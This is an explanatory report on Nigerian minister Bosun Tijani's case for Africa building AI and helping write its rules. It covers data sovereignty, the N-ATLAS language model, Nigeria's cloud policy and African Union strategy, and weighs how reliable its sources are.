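# Bosun Tijani on Africa's part in global AI governance

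## Who is Bosun Tijani, and on what record do his views rest?

Bosun Tijani (born 1977) is a Nigerian-British technology entrepreneur who has been Nigeria's Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy since August 2023. He argues that African countries must build artificial intelligence (AI) themselves and help write the rules for it. He thinks that if Africa only buys the technology, it will fall further behind the countries that make it, and that AI will affect the continent whether or not it helps write the rules.

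He made the demand to build most bluntly in September 2025 at GITEX Nigeria, a technology fair, where he said "we must produce, lead, and innovate", in the wording of Condia's *Africa can’t afford to be left behind in AI* (2025). His demand for a say in the rules goes back to his first months in office. In a conversation at Davos for African Business' *Bosun Tijani* (2024), he conceded that Nigeria might be late to the AI frontier but said it was taking part in the talks on how to govern the technology.

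### From technology hub to ministry

Tijani studied economics at the University of Jos in central Nigeria and took a master's degree in information systems at Warwick, in England, in 2007. He worked at the International Trade Centre, a Geneva agency that helps exporters in poorer countries, and then at PERA, a British innovation company, where he coordinated innovation agencies across Europe. In 2010 he and Femi Longe founded Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB) in Yaba, a district of Lagos. The hub, which opened in 2011, gives young technology companies mentors, money and a place to work. In 2019 it bought iHub, a similar centre in Kenya, and opened a design lab in Rwanda. Tijani headed CcHUB until he joined the government in 2023.

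Tijani has a doctorate in innovation and economic development from the University of Leicester. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Bosun Tijani*, he studied how networks help developing countries adopt and adapt innovations, and whether African countries could organise their innovation better along those lines. His thesis and later statements on AI seem to share the premise that a country gains from a technology mainly by building up its own people and institutions to work with it.

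Most of the biographical detail seems to come from a single text. ITU's *Bio HE Dr Bosun Tijani* (2026), UNITAR's *Dr. Bosun Tijani* and the World Economic Forum's profile share whole sentences, including one calling him "a pioneer in the African startup ecosystem". His office probably supplied the text. His posts and degrees are easy to check, but the praise is not an independent judgement of his work.

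African Business reported that President Bola Tinubu made Tijani minister without having met him. The choice surprised the Nigerian technology scene. In October 2023 the ministry started a programme to train three million people in technical skills, and within four months of taking office Tijani said it had funded 45 AI research projects. He also took over work on a national AI strategy that had begun under his predecessor, and the government launched the strategy in April 2025. He has been a trustee of UNITAR, the United Nations' training and research institute, since August 2024, and in 2026 he chaired the governing council of the International Telecommunication Union, another UN body.

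In August 2025 the American magazine TIME put Tijani on its yearly list of the 100 most influential people in AI. *Communications Minister, Elon Musk, others, make 2025 Time100 AI list* (Dogo, 2025) explains that TIME's editors and reporters choose the names after asking experts and industry leaders for recommendations. Dogo got the news from Tijani's media adviser. A place on the list is good evidence that people in the field notice him, but it is not an assessment of Nigerian policy.

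As far as dated reports show, Tijani remains minister as of December 2026. On 16 November, Ajayi (2026) reported in *Nigeria retains seat on ITU Council for 2027–2030* that Tijani had led Nigeria's delegation to a conference in Doha. Two weeks earlier, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) covered a talk in which Tijani listed what a country needs to benefit from AI.

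### The terms, and who can decide what

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that determine how AI is built and used. It ranges from national laws, such as a Nigerian statute on data protection, to international agreements, such as a declaration that two dozen governments sign at a summit. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that global agreements will not be enough for African states, which face more of the harm with less infrastructure and influence, and that these states must rely more on regional and national rules.

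Data sovereignty is a country's power to decide where data about its people is held, who may use it and who profits from it. For example, if a Lagos hospital keeps its patient records on a foreign company's servers abroad, data sovereignty concerns whether Nigerian law still determines who may train an AI system on those records. The Global South is the political group made up of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It excludes Australia, even though Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere.

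A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to understand and produce language. Such a model tends to handle a language poorly when few digital texts exist in it, even if millions of people speak it. N-ATLAS, a government-backed model for Nigerian languages, is meant to address this problem.

Three international bodies recur in Tijani's statements, and none of them can pass laws. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. According to Ajayi, its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. The states meet every four years, most recently in Doha in November 2026, and elect a smaller group, the ITU Council, to govern between meetings. The ITU's firmest power is over radio, because its treaty rules divide frequencies and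 satellite orbits among countries. It also issues technical standards, which are voluntary unless a national law makes them compulsory. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) describes it as "responsible for the regulation of digital technologies", which overstates its powers, since it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or oblige a state to pass an AI law.

The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) is a separate organisation with 52 member states, according to YNaija's *ATU Plenipotentiary Conference Kicks Off in Abuja* (2026). Its members also meet every four years to elect its leaders, set its priorities and prepare common positions for the ITU. Nigeria pressed them to agree on common positions before Doha, according to Odoh's *Nigeria Rallies ATU On Africa’s Telecommunication, Digital Development Ahead Of Doha Conference* (2026). A common position carries only political weight, because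 each state casts its own vote at the ITU. The ATU can also adopt declarations. At the July 2026 meeting in Abuja, its members committed to wider and cheaper internet access in a text described in YNaija's *Dr. Tijani Calls for Deeper Cooperation Among Member States* (2026), but each government still has to carry out that commitment at home.

The African Union, the continent's general political organisation, can act in more ways. In 2024 it adopted the AU Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding common policy to guide its member states. It can also draw up treaties, but these bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification can take a long time. The Malabo Convention, which Asiegbu and Okolo (2024) describe in *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* as a legal framework for data protection, dates from 2014 but came into force only in 2023. Davies (2026), in *Nigerian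 cyber security expert highlights Africa’s AI shortfall*, reported that the cybersecurity professor Ojo Emmanuel Ademola told a London audience in 2026 that Africa has plenty of vision on AI but "suffers from a shortage of implementation muscle".

Binding rules on AI in Africa therefore have to come mostly from national legislatures. As a Nigerian minister, Tijani has no seat in his country's legislature, which limits the weight of his statements. TechCabal's *Why Nigeria’s AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025) described his AI plan as still "largely ministerial in scope", since he had the president's approval but the legislature had been slow to follow.

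### What survives of what he has said

No signed newspaper article by Tijani on AI has been found from his years as minister. He may well have written about AI while he ran CcHUB, but those years remain largely unexplored. The only signed text found so far is the foreword to *AI in Nigeria*, a white paper from the consultancy PwC. The foreword is a general call to action, and staff often draft such forewords.

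The two long interviews with Tijani both date from 2024. The fuller one is *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024), which the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques printed as questions and answers. It is the longest text in his own words and the best single guide to how he reasons, but the transcript is rough. At one point it says Nigeria's focus "is not to be relentless", though the context suggests he meant the opposite, and elsewhere "a high solution" is almost certainly "an AI solution". Readers can therefore rely on the argument of a whole answer, but not on any single word. The other, the Davos conversation, is a press article in which the journalist chose the quotations and wrote the text between them.

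The record also includes two short written statements by Tijani. The first is two paragraphs in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), published around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He gave the second to Warwick Business School in 2026, before a London event on the National AI Trust, the governance body he has proposed for Nigeria.

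His speeches are less well documented, because the available sources are mainly quotations that reporters or press officers selected. Techsoma's *Africa’s Youth Is Our AI Superpower* quotes his keynote in Kigali, and BusinessDay (2025) quotes his New York speech on digital public infrastructure (shared state systems such as digital identity). His appearance at Moonshot, a technology conference in Lagos, lasted half an hour, according to The Podium Media, and TechCabal's *Nigeria’s tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria* quotes a few sentences from it. A press release from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, *Dr. Tijani Declares Artificial Intelligence Workshop Open* (2024), covers the opening of a workshop on the national AI strategy. ITU's *Nigeria’s Digital Economy* (2026), the programme entry for a session in Geneva on 8 July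 2026, lists him as a panellist but gives none of his remarks.

| Date | Place | Subject | Form and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | AI for development | Written statement (UK government) |
| February 2024 (published) | Davos | Africa's part in AI and its rules | Press interview (African Business) |
| 15 April 2024 | Abuja | National AI strategy | Press release (Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy) |
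| October 2024 | Lagos | AI as an economic opportunity | Press quotations (TechCabal) |
| 22 October 2024 (published) | Not stated | AI rules, skills and the Global South | Full interview (Groupe d'études géopolitiques) |
| April 2025 | Kigali | Talent, languages, sovereignty | Press quotations (Techsoma) |
| June 2025 | New York | Digital public infrastructure | Press quotations (BusinessDay) |
| 1 September 2025 | Abuja | AI in African development | Press quotations (Condia) |
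| 2026 | London | National AI Trust | Written statement (Warwick Business School) |
| 24 July 2026 | Abuja | Cooperation within the ATU | Press release (YNaija) |
| 3 November 2026 (reported) | Oxford Global Think Tank | Foundations for AI | Press quotations (Jeremiah) |

Press quotations of the same speech sometimes differ in ways that change the meaning. Arise News' *Bosun Tijani Warns Africa Risks Falling Behind* (2025) quotes Tijani as saying at GITEX Nigeria that AI would widen the gap between nations "if we are not delivering". ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria’s Communications Minister urges Africa to embrace AI for growth* (2025) quotes the sentence without that condition, which makes it an unconditional forecast. Neither outlet printed a transcript that would show which wording is correct. Both report that he warned Africa could end up as a consumer of other people's products.

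Reports of when and where Tijani made his remarks are also sometimes unreliable. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* places his sentence about Nigeria as "a nation of innovators and entrepreneurs" at the launch of a research grant scheme in October 2023, while Ripples Nigeria places it at the Bletchley summit. He may have used it twice, but a mix-up is at least as likely. The Bletchley speech survives only in fragments, and the longest, in Quenum's *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* (2023), has a visible cut in the middle.

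The headline of Tech Africa News' *Dr. Bosun Tijani Advocates for Digital Public Infrastructure* credits a keynote to the minister, but Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who heads the government's information technology agency, delivered it on his behalf. Such a speech is evidence of the official position but very weak evidence of Tijani's own thinking.

That distinction is hard to draw even in his own statements, because a minister speaks for a government. In the release on the April 2024 workshop, the "Federal Government" instructs the participants to write a workable strategy, and then Tijani gives the same instruction. His reaction to the TIME list, in the ministry's *Honourable Minister Dr Bosun Tijani Named Alongside Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Others* (2025), ends with the trillion-dollar economy that President Tinubu has promised. The report on the ATU meeting that YNaija published is also a ministry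 release. It quotes Tijani on working together and mutual trust, but the more political promise, to deepen Africa's voice in global digital governance, appears in the press office's own words, next to the president's slogan.

Accounts of the London event differ on important points. Warwick Business School reported that the National AI Trust would sit apart from the Nigerian government. The ministry's version, *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision*, includes the same quotations from Tijani but omits that line. Tijani himself, however, had called the Trust "independent" in his written statement before the event. In the school's account, one of its representatives also credits him with securing over $2 billion for a national fibre-optic network, whereas in the ministry's account he is still working to raise it.

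Tijani's own view is easiest to recognise where he says something an official text would be unlikely to contain. At Davos, he warned African governments to be careful with a continental approach to AI, a few months before the African Union adopted one. In the October 2024 interview, he contradicted fellow ministers who were content to adapt Europe's AI law to their own countries. He spoke in the first person both times and didn't mention the president's programme.

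## Why does he say Africa must build AI, and what does he ask on data and languages?

Tijani's case for building AI starts from trade. According to Condia, he said at GITEX Nigeria on 1 September 2025 that Africa must not be a continent "importing food, services, and innovation", and that AI therefore had to sit "at the very center of our strategy". Condia's report shares wording with the organisers' press release, which MEA Tech Watch published as *The Hon. Bosun Tijani's GITEX NIGERIA Address to World Leaders* (2025), so the organisers probably chose the surviving quotes.

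Tijani warns of a widening gap between nations. His reasoning seems to be that a country that buys its AI abroad sends money out and gains little practice in making it, while the sellers use the money and experience to build their next systems, leaving the buyer further behind. By this reasoning, a government that wants to break the pattern has to plan for AI from the start. Condia counted only 16 African countries with a national AI strategy at the time.

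Tijani combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is economic, that Africa earns little from technology that others make. The second is about representation, that models built elsewhere contain little information about African languages and daily life. The third is about control, essentially data sovereignty. He supports the claim about representation with a figure and a cause, and the economic claim with one concrete mechanism, but he mostly just asserts the claim about control.

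### Who earns

The comparison with food is weaker than it sounds, because importing is not a loss in itself. A Nigerian bank that rents a foreign AI model, for example, may save more than it pays. Tijani did not estimate what Africa spends on foreign AI or what it could earn by making its own.

He was more specific in July 2025, when the telecoms company MTN opened a $150 million data centre in Lagos. Local hosting keeps "our data and capital local, reducing the need to spend scarce foreign exchange", he said, as quoted by Emmason (2025) in *Federal Gov't Backs Local Hosting, Targets Digital Sovereignty*. Local hosting does save foreign exchange, because foreign cloud companies usually charge in dollars, whereas MTN's new cloud service charges in local currency. But some money still goes abroad. The government's cloud policy of August 2026 offers exemptions from import duty on servers and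 cooling equipment, presumably because investors will have to buy them from other countries. MTN's parent company is South African, so some of the profit also leaves Nigeria, though not Africa.

In his 2026 statements, "producing" meant something more modest than it had in his GITEX speech. When the government released the cloud policy, he said Nigeria should stop being mainly a consumer of cloud infrastructure and become "a competitive location" for it, according to the ministry's *Federal Government Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy to Drive Investment* (2026). Such a location can host other people's technology. In November 2026 he named five foundations for benefiting from AI: connectivity, computing and data infrastructure, data, skills and research, and policy and institutions. Government can pay for these, he said, but "it is businesses that will build the growth", according to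 Jeremiah's report. These goals are easier to achieve than inventing AI in Africa.

### Who holds the data

Tijani has said little about data sovereignty, and most of it in passing. He told the audience at MTN's data centre that local hosting is how to "ensure digital sovereignty". He has also used the phrase about language models, without defining it either time.

He made his fullest statement alongside the cloud policy on 17 August 2026. He called the approach "deliberately open and investment-oriented", invited foreign providers to serve Africa from Nigeria, and said the government would apply sovereignty requirements "only where they are genuinely necessary". The policy therefore has no general requirement to keep commercial data in Nigeria.

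The stricter rules cover "sovereign data", which Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains in detail. The term covers data that the federal government generates, plus data generated under federal regulation that the government has specifically designated. There are four levels:

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4, classified | National security, critical infrastructure | Hosting and processing in Nigeria, with encryption keys under government control |
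| 3, highly sensitive | Regulated personal, financial, biometric and health data | Storage in Nigeria, processing in approved environments |
| 2, sensitive | Routine administrative records | Partly foreign hosting, with permission |
| 1, open | Public information | No restriction on location |

An agency that wants to add data to this list must show a committee chaired by Tijani's office that no less restrictive measure would protect the national interest. Levels 3 and 4 also need the president's approval. A private hospital in Lagos could therefore keep patient records on servers abroad, subject to the ordinary data protection law, unless the government had designated those records. When Templars wrote, the sovereignty part of the policy was itself still waiting for the president's approval.

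The rules depend on the type of data, not the host's nationality, so an American company with servers in Nigeria could qualify. Keeping data in Nigeria therefore doesn't guarantee Nigerian control over it, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. Government-held encryption keys guard against this, but the policy requires them only at level 4.

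Tijani treats foreign technology companies as investors, while others speak of them more harshly. At the MTN opening, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, head of the information technology agency NITDA, said that Nigeria would power its own cloud if international companies would not build there. His agency had nevertheless put representatives of Google, Amazon, IBM, Oracle and Microsoft on its working group for a national cloud, according to Nairametrics' *NITDA pushes for local data hosting to boost Nigeria's tech ecosystem* (2025).

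### Whose languages the models know

At the ATU's July 2026 conference in Abuja, Tijani said that modern AI systems support less than 2% of African languages, as Ajayi and Dogo reported in *Communications minister unveils network to promote African languages in AI*. According to the Telecoms Chamber's summary in *MTN Champions Africa's Digital Future*, he had said in New York in September 2025 that one cause is that developers train their models mainly on English, which risks excluding millions of people.

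Ajayi and Dogo also report him as saying that Africa has nearly a tenth of the world's languages. That must be a mistake, by him or by them. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, according to Business Journal's *Pleias, GSMA Launch 'CommonLingua', Open Source Language Identification Model*, and the world has about 7,000, so the share is closer to a third. Two per cent of 2,000 would be 40 languages, but whether that figure is right depends on what counts as support, which Tijani did not say.

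Tests confirm a gap between English and African languages, but it varies a great deal between models. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model did better in English than it did on average in African languages, and translating into African languages was especially hard. Yet Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human graders marked models' answers to 59 questions, with a top mark of 8. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.6 when prompted in English and 4.4 in Igbo. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download, scored 3.0 in English and 0.7 in Igbo.

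The Google and OpenAI models in these tests are more than a year old, and their successors probably do better. If foreign companies close the language gap on their own, Tijani could no longer cite representation as a reason for Africa to build models, and he would have to argue from money and control.

Better scores alone would not lower the cost of using AI in African languages. At an AI summit in Abuja in November 2025, Chioma Agwuedo of the non-profit TechHerNG said that output in Yoruba costs four times as much as in English, according to TechCabal's *Delve into AI*. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes. She probably meant that a system designed around English splits a Yoruba sentence into many more tokens than an English one.

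### N-ATLAS, the model he points to

Nigeria's response is N-ATLAS (Nigerian Atlas for Languages and AI at Scale), an open-source AI model for African languages. The government announced it in April 2024, and Tijani launched the first version in New York on 20 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. He called it the first step towards making Africa "a contributor and leader in shaping AI's future", in a post quoted in Open Source For You's *Nigeria Unveils Open Source N-ATLAS AI Model to Champion African Languages* (2025). He presented it to The Guardian (Nigeria) as proof that Africa was already shaping AI and not merely catching up (*Minister, Sanusi showcase Nigeria's N-ATLAS*).

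Awarri, a Lagos start-up, built N-ATLAS with NITDA and the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. N-ATLAS consists of five models. Four turn speech into text, one each for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The fifth is a large language model that reads and writes the three Nigerian languages and English. In November 2026 Tijani added Ibibio to the list of languages, but the description of the first version does not include it.

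Thousands of Nigerians recorded their voices for the speech models on LangEasy, a platform that Awarri built. They spoke Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Nigerian Pidgin, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). Awarri's lead engineer said that many Nigerians speak their languages fluently but cannot write them, which is a good reason to start with speech.

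Awarri built the text model by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B, which means that it took a finished model from Meta and trained it further. Awarri says this in the model card, a technical description it published as *N-ATLaS-LLM* (2025). The added training data came to about 392 million tokens, with roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba and 318,000 in English. Awarri took some of the data from open datasets and generated some from Nigerian news sites. It translated other parts, including some of the Yoruba, with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, then had people check and correct the results.

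Awarri's human raters gave the model good marks in every language except Yoruba. Some of their scores are hard to trust. For Hausa, they gave a perfect 5.00 for usefulness and 1.11 for bias and fairness. An outside test, *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), compared the model with Llama-3 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model, on seven kinds of task, including translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. The table shows both sets of results, and the outside scores are averages out of 100.

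| Language | Awarri's raters (out of 5) | Llama-3 8B Instruct | N-ATLAS | N-ATLAS, given sample answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

The gains are large. In one sample problem, the testers asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. N-ATLAS replied in the language of each question and got the right answer, 540 metres, in English and Yoruba, but it gave 1,260 in Igbo and 180 in Hausa. Llama answered the Yoruba question in English, adding "whatever that means" after words it could not interpret. N-ATLAS is clearly better than Llama in Nigerian languages, but it is still too unreliable to teach a child arithmetic in Igbo.

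Some of the improvement may come from Meta's base model. The model card gives a maximum length of 131,072 tokens, which matches Llama 3.1, but the testers used the original Llama 3 for comparison, an earlier and weaker release. If Awarri started from Llama 3.1, the table overstates what the Nigerian training added.

N-ATLAS gives Nigerians more control than ChatGPT gives its customers, because they can alter it and run it on their own machines, and Meta cannot switch it off. But Meta chose the data for most of the model's training and did that training on its own computers. The vocabulary is the same size as Llama's, so N-ATLAS probably splits Yoruba into just as many fragments and does not reduce the cost that Agwuedo described. A much better version would need either a better foreign base model or far more computing power than Nigeria has put into this one. N-ATLAS supports Tijani's claim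 that Africans can contribute to AI, but it is weak evidence of control.

Tijani's description of N-ATLAS as "open source" is also generous. Anyone may use it for free in a service with up to 1,000 active users a month, but a larger service needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. Open-source licences usually set no such limit. Awarri's chief executive, Silas Adekunle, said in July 2026 that more than 5,000 developers had built on N-ATLAS. The text model's download page at one point showed 259 downloads in a month. The two figures measure different things, but the download figure is not a sign of wide use.

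Collecting more language data still looks like a sensible priority. Issaka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model, an eighth the size of N-ATLAS, and it matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba and Twi. They concluded that scarce data holds these languages back more than model size does. In New York, Tijani had asked MTN to pay for collecting such data and called the work vital for Africa's digital sovereignty, according to News Central's *MTN Backs Africa's AI Language Datasets*. MTN's chief executive, Ralph Mupita, said he accepted the challenge.

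### From N-ATLAS to the APLAS Network

At the Abuja conference in July 2026, Tijani announced a continental version of the project, which its partners call ATLAS Umoja AI. ATLAS stands for African Tongues and Languages at Scale, and *umoja* is Swahili for unity. The Nigerian Communications Commission called it the APLAS Network in *Nigeria Calls for Stronger African Unity Ahead of Global Telecoms Elections*, and the state news agency called it "Atlas Mojo". Both names appear to be mishearings.

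The governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo back the network, according to GSMA (2026), the London-based association of mobile phone operators, which is also a partner. The other partners are the companies Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. They plan to share expertise, datasets and good practice. The network is so far an agreement to cooperate, and GSMA's announcement included no budget, list of languages or date for a model. Tijani said that AI's benefits "must be built on our own languages, cultures and knowledge systems".

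The network also absorbed an earlier GSMA project with the motto "In Africa. By Africa. For Africa". In April 2026, GSMA had released CommonLingua under that motto, a tool that identifies a text's language and covers 61 African languages. Its co-developer, Pleias, is a French company, as Okeke (2026) notes in *GSMA and Pleias Launch CommonLingua to Fix AI's African Language Problem*.

### Computing power

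Good data is enough to adapt a small model, but training a large one takes computing power, and Africa has very little. At GITEX Africa in 2026, Abdullahi put the continent's share of the world's data centre and computing capacity at about 0.6%, compared with 15 to 19% of the world's population, according to Tech Digest's *Nigeria advocates cloud sovereignty as key to Africa's digital independence*. To match its share of population, Africa would need at least 25 times its present share of capacity.

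The figure supports Tijani's warning about dependence but also makes his remedy look far off. The government hopes the cloud policy will attract $250 million of private investment in the first year and $750 million within two years. MTN expects to spend $285 million on the two phases of its Lagos data centre alone. Tijani said in November 2026 that the government was also setting up shared computing capacity for researchers, but Jeremiah's report does not give its size. Electricity and long-term finance are further obstacles, according to Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes data sovereignty and digital independence*. That article also describes a cheaper option for small countries, "data embassies", in which several states share one facility and each keeps legal authority over its own data. Tijani does not discuss the idea in his published remarks on the cloud.

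### Foreign partners, paid voices and privacy

Critics can fairly say that Tijani's programme for independence relies on outsiders at almost every step. Meta supplied the base model, Google and OpenAI supplied some of the translations, and the American non-profit data.org was among the partners. His answer, so far as he has given one, is that Africa will achieve this independence through partnerships, as the Sunday Times reported in *MTN champions Africa's digital future* (2025). That is consistent with his openness to foreign cloud companies, but it works only if Africans gain skills and ownership along the way. The cloud policy requires investors who receive incentives to transfer knowledge and train people, though it is too new to show results.

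He has said less about the people whose voices were used to build N-ATLAS. Awarri thanks its contributors in the model card and describes all the training data as "either publicly available or government-approved for use". Awarri does not mention pay there, and government approval does not mean the speakers consented. If a company buys a commercial licence, the terms give contributors no share of the fee.

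Others have proposed ways for people to be paid for their data or to bargain over it. On the Mozilla Data Collective, people who contribute recordings keep ownership, set the price and receive all of it, while the buyer pays a 5% fee on top. At the Abuja summit in November 2025, Oluwaseun Adepoju argued for trying out data cooperatives that bargain for their members. Adepoju is managing partner of Co-Creation Hub, which Tijani co-founded. Seyi Olufemi of NUBIA AI was closer to Tijani's practice, saying that Africans should build the tools before they discuss compensation. But people have little left to bargain with once a developer has their recordings.

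The charge about privacy comes from Alakitan and Makinde, two researchers who want African ownership as much as Tijani does. In *Africa Needs to Achieve AI Sovereignty for Economic Development*, they divide Nigerian digital policy since 2015 into two periods. The first focused on digitising government, and the second, which began in 2023 and is largely Tijani's, on training people and expanding the digital economy. They find that neither put citizens' privacy or data ethics first.

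Nigeria does have a Data Protection Act, passed in 2023 shortly before Tijani took office, and the cloud policy, published after their research, sets tighter rules on where health and biometric records are stored and who may process them. As Templars describes them, these rules give citizens no new rights against the government that holds the data. In his statement on the policy, Tijani spoke of protecting the government's "most sensitive digital assets" and did not mention privacy.

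## What rules and institutions does he want Africans to build?

Tijani wants Africans to write their own rules for AI, but he is wary of leaving that to continental bodies. The most ambitious shared text so far is the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024.

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recommends that each government write a national AI strategy, raise money for AI at home, train specialists and keep them in Africa, and regulate the most advanced systems flexibly. It says governments should start by enforcing existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition, amend them where AI causes new harms, and then look for gaps, for example in the protection of gig workers. It also recommends setting up independent institutions to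 oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give victims a way to seek redress.

None of this binds governments. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy, and face no penalty if they don't. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, call it a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules. Under the strategy's timetable, governments were to write their strategies and set up governance frameworks in 2025 and 2026, a review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. In 2024 the African Union counted six countries with a separate AI strategy, and Nigeria was not yet one of them. African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* later put the number at fifteen, citing the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

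The African Union observes that a handful of companies now hold most of the data about Africans, while African developers cannot access most of the data their own governments and firms collect. It wants personal data protected and other data shared more freely, including across borders through regional pools. Each country decides which data must stay within its borders. Nigeria's cloud policy makes that decision for government data, which fits the African Union's strategy, although the policy is aimed more at attracting investors than at sharing data with neighbouring countries.

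The African Union also wants African countries to take common positions in global talks on AI. It blames the continent's small part in these talks on the cost of travelling to cities in rich countries, poor information about meetings and a lack of technical knowledge among officials. It proposes that the AU Commission, its permanent secretariat, coordinate the governments and hold workshops before major events to agree on those positions.

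### Tijani on continental rules

Tijani does not appear to have commented publicly on the strategy. He discussed AI with Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, when they met in Addis Ababa, but according to TechandBiz, a main topic was whether the African Union might join Project BRIDGE, Nigeria's fibre-optic network. His view of the strategy therefore has to be inferred from his statements on continental cooperation in general.

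Tijani had already warned about a continental approach at Davos in 2024. In Kigali in April 2025, he spoke about the dangers of centralising African AI too much and argued for many connected centres of innovation, according to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *#WeekInReview* (2025). This is the press office's summary, but it matches what he said at Davos. At GITEX Nigeria that September, he set out four priorities for the continent, and the first was to balance national sovereignty with shared governance. He was keener on sharing the costs of computing power, connectivity and clean energy, saying "No single country can carry this financial burden alone", as quoted in *Unite on AI or Be Left Behind* (Amonimo, 2025).

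He seems to want African governments to pool money and coordinate their standards while each keeps the final say over its own rules. Most of the AU strategy is compatible with that, because it leaves lawmaking to member states. The African Union's proposal for a continental AI Ethics Board fits less well. The board would review applications from research groups that plan large new systems with major effects on African societies, but the strategy does not specify whether it could refuse them. If it could, a Nigerian developer might need approval from outside Nigeria to build a bigger successor to N-ATLAS. A milder tension concerns Europe's AI law, which the African Union lists among the practices to consider but which Tijani did not want African countries simply to adapt.

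The other continental text is the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025 at the first Global AI Summit on Africa. African Business says 49 countries backed it, but the right number is probably 52. CIL (2025), a newsletter from a law centre in Singapore, counted 52 countries plus the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, international organisations and companies. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the same number. The list includes Nigeria but not Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

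The signatories promised to support national AI policies in line with the AU strategy, to share regulatory experience, and to build a common framework for open African datasets and models. They also endorsed an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa and announced a $60 billion AI fund. The declaration sets no deadlines and names no contributors to the fund. The Kenyan firm Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre coordinated work on the text, and the American Gates Foundation supported the launch, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025).

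There is no known comment by Tijani on the declaration either. He attended the Smart Africa meeting that decided to create the Africa AI Council, and he flew home on the day of the signing. His ministry left the declaration out of its review of his week. The signatories are listed only as countries, so it is unclear who signed for Nigeria.

The declaration is nonetheless close to what he said at the summit. He wanted Africa to use the opportunities of AI "without compromising sovereignty", as Techsoma reported, and the declaration's first principle is sovereignty. The signatories also promised computing centres in all regions of Africa, similar to his network of connected centres. Gomera (2025), in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, quotes him as saying that "AI is local, but some solutions are global", which sums up his position well enough but leaves open which rules should be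 local.

### Nigeria's National AI Strategy

Tijani first tried to produce African-made policy by recruiting African authors. In 2023 he called for leading AI researchers, ideally of Nigerian descent, to help write a national framework, according to CoinGeek's *African ministers adopts landmark AI strategy to drive digitalization*. He presumably wanted people who knew both the technology and the country, and hoped to avoid relying on foreign consultants. Such researchers spent a year working on the draft, according to *Nigerian Officials are Banking On a New Investment Fund for Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the drafting took place in April 2024 at the workshop in Abuja that Tijani opened.

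The ministry launched the finished strategy in April 2025, which is the best date to use for the launch. Some reports give other dates because they refer to earlier steps. The ministry released a first draft in August 2024, as TechCabal reported. NCAIR (2026), the government's centre for AI and robotics, marked two years of the strategy in April 2026, so it must have been counting from the Abuja workshop.

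Two of the strategy's five pillars concern rules, one on responsible and ethical AI and the other on a governance framework. But only legislation could make such rules binding, and several bills are under consideration, according to *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One would create a National AI Commission to oversee AI development, and another deals with digital sovereignty and fair payment for data.

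Tijani also set up the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of developers, researchers and businesses that started with $1.5 million. His ministry says the network's purpose is safe and ethical AI. But when he presented it to the Gates Foundation in Kigali, its two working groups dealt with data and infrastructure, not rules.

### The National AI Trust

The Trust is Tijani's most original proposal for an institution. He presented his vision for it in June 2026 at a two-day meeting at Warwick Business School's London site, but the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved the Trust by 4 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced approval*.

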